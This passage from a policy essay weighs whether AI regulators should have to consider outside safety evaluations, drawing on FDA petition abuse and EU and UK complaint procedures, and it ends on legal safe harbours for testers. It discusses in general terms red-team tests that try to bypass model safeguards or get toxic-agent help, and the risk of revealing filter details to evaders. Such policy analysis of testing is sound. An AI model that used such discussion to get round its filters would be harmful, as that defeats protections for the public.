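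If each official costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the total would be between $250,000 and $1 million a year. That is a noticeable but bearable 2.5 to 10 per cent of the American testing institute's $10 million budget. A state attorney general's office with no AI specialists would find it much harder to hire five of them than to pay them. The cost falls if officials spend more time on the most worrying papers and less on the rest. Spending ten hours on each of the 200 papers and 30 more on each of the 40 most worrying would take 3,200 hours, or two full-time officials.

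A submission that takes 40 hours to review costs the regulator about $5,000. If one paper in 200 revealed a serious danger that the regulator would otherwise have missed, finding each such danger would cost $1 million. That seems cheap if the model helps people make toxic agents, but expensive if it is only rude to customers. If the rate were one paper in 2,000, the cost would be $10 million, and the case for the duty would be much weaker. Nobody knows the true rate, so a two-year trial that published it could be useful to both supporters and opponents of the duty.

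These estimates assume that people submit papers in good faith. AI systems can now write a plausible safety paper in minutes, and a regulator that received 2,000 submissions would need more than twelve officials working for a year to give each one 10 hours. The regulator could first spend half an hour checking whether each paper included its transcripts, its grading rules, the version tested and a named person who vouched for it. If 1,800 failed, the screening and the remaining 200 papers would take 3,000 hours, less than a year's work for two officials. Fabricated transcripts would still get through sometimes, but the check would make each fake more work to produce, and the person who vouched for it would risk more than having it rejected.

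### Petitions as a weapon

Competitors are more persistent than spammers, and makers of brand-name drugs have shown how they can exploit a duty to respond. Anyone can file a citizen petition asking the FDA to take or refrain from an action, and the agency must respond. A generic drug is a cheaper copy that can cut the original's sales within months, so the original's maker has a strong reason to ask the FDA to require more tests before approving it. According to Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016), brand-name companies filed 92 per cent of the petitions about pending generics between 2011 and 2015.

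Most of these petitions failed. Carrier (2018), in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*, reported that the FDA had denied 92 per cent of them, and 98 per cent of those filed within six months of the end of a drug's legal protection. Bayer filed one about its Mirena contraceptive a day before the patent expired. The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives a lower denial rate. Of the 265 petitions it covers, resolved between 2008 and 2023, the agency denied 71 per cent outright, partly granted 22 per cent and fully granted 4 per cent. The two rates probably differ mainly because of how they treat partly granted petitions. If those count as denials, the FDA's table for 2011 to 2015 gives 93 per cent.

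The best-known case concerned Vancocin, an antibiotic capsule for a dangerous gut infection. ViroPharma bought the drug in 2004 and had nearly quadrupled its price per capsule by 2011. The Federal Trade Commission's 2017 *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company made 43 submissions to the FDA and filed three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to keep generic versions off the market. ViroPharma's own consultant had warned in 2005 that the company could not persuade the agency without clinical data, and the submissions contained none. Sixteen independent experts unanimously rejected its claims in 2009, but the company carried on. In April 2012 the FDA dismissed the last of the filings and approved three generics the same day. The commission put the cost to patients and other buyers at hundreds of millions of dollars.

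No court decided whether this was true. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the commission had sued under a provision for companies that are breaking the law or about to, and ViroPharma had stopped years earlier (Justia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Shire ViroPharma Inc*, 2019). The trial judge had rejected the company's defence that its right to petition the government protected it, according to the law firm Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission's Wings*.

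ViroPharma's filings could delay competitors only because the FDA generally resolved a company's petitions before it approved competing drugs, or at the same time. Congress had tried to break that link in 2007. The FDA may not delay a generic because of a later petition unless public health requires it, and it must now answer such petitions within 150 days. Carrier was sceptical, arguing that the agency's figures hide some delays because it counts none that fall within the deadline. But the FDA received only four such petitions in the year to September 2023, and none delayed an approval. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped, because there it threatened to identify petitions filed mainly to cause delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission.

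An AI duty modelled on this would be harder to abuse. Developers of general-purpose models don't need approval before release, so a competitor's submission would not delay one. It could still cause some bad publicity and a few days' work for the developer's lawyers. If a legislature later required a licence before release, it would recreate the incentive that ViroPharma allegedly acted on, and would need a rule that reading a submission never suspends a licensing decision.

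The FDA's experience with drug petitions also suggests that drafters should not let regulators dismiss evaluations for bad faith or apparent lack of merit. Congress let the FDA summarily reject a petition if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face, but Carrier reported that the agency had never used this power. Officials can't tell a company's motives from its petition, and few would risk dismissing a safety concern after a quick look. A rule based on missing transcripts is much easier to apply than one based on bad faith.

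Deadlines can also distort an agency's priorities. When drug makers guarding a monopoly petition the FDA about a pending generic, the agency has a deadline of months to respond. The FDA complains that the law makes it put these petitions ahead of others that raise important safety concerns, and that it has met the deadline partly by taking staff from other work. *Petitioning the FDA to Improve Pharmaceutical, Device and Public Health Safety* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2016) covers 346 petitions from individuals, non-profits and others outside the industry. The FDA took 2.85 years on average to decide them, and almost 13 years to decide one.

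### Secrets and dangerous details

A good submission about an AI system's answers on toxic agents includes the prompts used, and perhaps the answers themselves. A regulator that collected 200 such submissions a year would be an attractive target for hackers. Existing petition systems add to the risk of disclosure because they are meant to be public. The FDA normally posts citizen petitions online, and the EPA publishes its reasons for refusing a petition in the Federal Register.

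The regulator's answer could also expose the developer's secrets. If officials rejected the university's paper because the developer's records showed that a new filter blocked those prompts, a full explanation would describe the filter to anyone trying to get around it. The regulator could publish a short answer and give the university group a longer one in confidence. The group might then be unable to challenge the reasons publicly, which weakens the duty, but I don't expect developers to hand over their records on any other terms.

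### Whether a duty would change anything

A regulator can meet a duty to answer by sending a standard letter. The FDA's record on this is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that, of 346 petitions, the FDA had decided 204 and granted at least one substantive request in only 23 of those. Another 127 were still waiting in 2016. But many refusals contained point-by-point rebuttals, and the outcome depended partly on the evidence. The attorneys general of Connecticut and Illinois each won stronger warnings on a drug after submitting data prepared by an academic group or a consumer organisation. Four earlier petitions from the same offices had no such data, and all failed.

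A duty to consider outside evaluations would achieve little, however thoughtful the response, if it fell on a body without powers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has said that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The centre's article *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

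Leicht fears that testing without consequences does harm, because each time a company releases a model despite an alarming result, people get more used to ignoring the next one. A regulator that sent two hundred letters a year announcing no further action could speed this up. Leicht would like evaluations to end in a recommendation, ranging from no release to release without limits. A submission form could ask for such a recommendation, and a regulator that declined to act could say what further evidence would change its decision.

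Some campaigners who think AI could cause human extinction reject evaluation regimes. They argue that testing makes the public prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to prove that it is safe. They add that evaluators depend on companies for access and draw talent and money away from the campaign for binding limits. Their complaint about the burden of proof is a reasonable one, because under a duty to consider outside tests, the model stays on sale while officials review them. But regulators can have this duty even where companies must prove safety, and EU pesticide law contains both requirements. If legislators put the burden of proof on AI developers, outside tests would probably matter more than they do now.

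### Why not commission the tests instead

A regulator that ordered its own tests could choose the question, require proper access and avoid a flood of unsolicited evaluations. Several proposals go in this direction. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, because safety claims currently rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a register of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Connecticut is running a pilot in which the state may approve up to five such organisations. Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI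 Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically pick and pay their certifiers under these schemes, and proposes compulsory insurance instead.

Commissioned tests are better for deciding contested cases but worse for finding problems the regulator hasn't thought of. The FDA had no plan to check whether heartburn tablets deteriorated in a warm cupboard until an outside laboratory reported that they did. Insurers might review some outside research, since they would have to pay for a disaster. But they care about the losses they cover and have no reason to tell the public what they learn.

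Reading submissions also costs less than commissioning tests. The lowest estimate for the most limited kind of audit of an AI company was $300,000, more than it would cost to spend 10 hours on each of 200 submissions. A regulator that can afford three commissioned tests a year could use the submissions to choose which three.

### Six procedures that already exist

Legislators could model the procedure on existing laws, several of which let outsiders submit evidence to an official, or in one case a company, and expect a response.

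| Procedure | Who can use it, and what they need | Deadline | What the sender gets | If the sender disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals petition | Anyone, with facts showing that a rule or order is necessary | 90 days | A decision, with published reasons for a refusal | A lawsuit within 60 days, and usually a fresh hearing |
| US vehicle defect petition | Any interested person, with facts | 120 days | A decision, with published reasons for a refusal | Almost nothing, because courts won't review a refusal to investigate |
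| US drug petition (FDA) | Anyone, with a full statement of grounds | 180 days | A decision or a provisional reply | Court review of a final decision |
| EU deforestation "substantiated concern" | Anyone, with a reasoned claim based on verifiable information | 30 days | News of the follow-up, with reasons | Court review for those with a sufficient interest |
| UK online safety super-complaint | Expert bodies that Ofcom accepts as eligible and independent | About 90 days once Ofcom accepts the body | A published response | Judicial review |
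| EU trusted flagger notice | Organisations that a national authority has approved | "Without undue delay" | Priority and a decision from the platform, not the regulator | The platform's complaints system or an outside dispute body |

Regulators don't always meet their deadlines for answering petitions. In September 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor who was betting against Tesla's shares, petitioned the US road safety regulator to investigate reports of Tesla cars accelerating suddenly. The agency had 120 days to respond but took more than 15 months. In January 2021, after checking the crash data, it denied the petition because it had concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. The agency considered the petition despite Sparks's financial interest in Tesla's failure, and its findings favored Tesla.

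The chemicals petition gives outsiders the strongest remedy. If the EPA refuses a petition or does not respond within 90 days, the statute (GovInfo) lets the petitioner sue and have a judge consider the matter afresh. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (Environmental Law Reporter), a federal court held that the EPA's published reasons are not open to ordinary review, so the petitioner has to prove the case from the beginning.

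That remedy is slow, and a win can be overturned on appeal. Campaigners against fluoride in drinking water petitioned the EPA in 2016 and won in court in 2024. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, set the ruling aside. The court did not address the science, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*. It sent the case back to the same judge, who must now decide on the evidence as it stood in August 2020, without the toxicology report on which he had largely relied.

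The EU's deforestation law bars goods such as coffee, cocoa and beef from its market if they come from recently cleared land. An earlier law on illegal timber allowed but did not require authorities to check a company after receiving a substantiated concern. The new law requires them to assess each concern diligently and impartially, and to protect the identity of those who submit it. Its main rules are due to apply to larger companies from 30 December 2026, so nobody yet knows how authorities will cope with this duty.

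Super-complaint and trusted-flagger systems limit the number of submissions by restricting who can make them. Trusted flaggers, who report illegal content to online platforms, can also lose their status if they send too many inaccurate notices. These systems are easier to run, but an unknown university group would have to persuade a recognised organisation to submit its paper.

### The university's paper under two of them

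Suppose an AI law copied the deforestation procedure. The university group submits its paper with the 40 transcripts and its grading rules, which count as verifiable information. It also has to allege a breach of the law, so it argues that the developer stopped after the first refusal and therefore failed to evaluate the model properly. The regulator obtains the developer's transcripts and has all 240 graded blind, which takes about a week.

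The regulator has to tell the group within 30 days what it is doing. It might write that it found 4 of the 6 answers usable and has opened an investigation, or that it found none usable and is closing the file. Either reply would arrive while the model was still on sale. If the regulator sent one vague sentence, the group could go to court only if national law treated its interest as sufficient, so a group in one country might be able to sue when a group in another could not.

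Suppose the law copied the chemicals petition, which covers rules and orders. A sensible group would ask for a rule requiring developers to test for this kind of help with a search tool connected and with persistent users. After 90 days, the regulator refuses and publishes its view that the grading was too generous. The group sues within 60 days. At the hearing, the group's graders and the developer's could both give evidence before a judge who does not have to defer to the regulator's opinion. The paper would have a better chance there than in any other forum.

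A judge might take three years to decide, and by then the developer would have replaced the model several times. A general rule would still apply to the newer models, so a petition is suited to requesting one, while a concern is suited to warning about a single product. A legislature could offer both procedures, as American vehicle law does with petitions about defects and petitions about safety standards.

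The developer needs some protection under either procedure. It should see the submission, with the most dangerous passages handled securely, and have a chance to reply before the regulator publishes anything critical. The regulator should not publish an accusation it hasn't checked. Evidence in the developer's favour should also count, including an outside test that failed to find the danger. If a paper reaches authorities in several EU countries, one should respond on behalf of all of them, so that the developer doesn't have to explain the same 200 transcripts to each one.

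### Protecting the people who test

A duty to consider outside evaluations would do little good if outsiders are afraid to submit them. AI companies' terms of service often forbid users to try to bypass a model's safeguards, which may be most of what a safety test involves. A company can close a researcher's account partway through the work or threaten to sue. X's failed lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate shows that a tester can win and still spend months in court. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, told a 2024 workshop that the lack of protection against retaliation is among the main obstacles auditors face.

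Many speakers at the same workshop wanted safe harbours like those the California report later recommended. Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a two-part version in 2024. A legal safe harbour would stop companies suing people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and a technical one would stop companies closing the testers' accounts. The technical part may matter more in practice, because few researchers are ever sued, while anyone who sends hundreds of alarming prompts may trigger an automatic ban.

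Existing American protections for researchers fit AI testing poorly. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. That policy is about security flaws in computers, so it may not cover a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice, and it can't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for researchers who test generative AI, largely because it thought the real obstacle was platforms' control over accounts, which copyright law could not remove.

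Some tests carry legal risk even when the developer cooperates. A researcher who checks whether an image model will produce sexual pictures of children may commit a crime if it does. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests. Testing whether a model will give laboratory instructions for a toxic agent raises a similar problem in some countries, and a university's lawyers may stop the project before anyone checks whether it is legal.

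A safe harbour should not protect someone who immediately posts working prompts online, or who claims to be a researcher only after the company catches them. The law could require testers to keep records, collect no more dangerous material than they need, and tell the developer and the regulator before publishing. It could also protect any group that submits its paper to the regulator, by requiring a developer who sues over the paper to show that the group acted in bad faith. That would give the hypothetical university group a reason to send its paper to the regulator before sending it to a newspaper.
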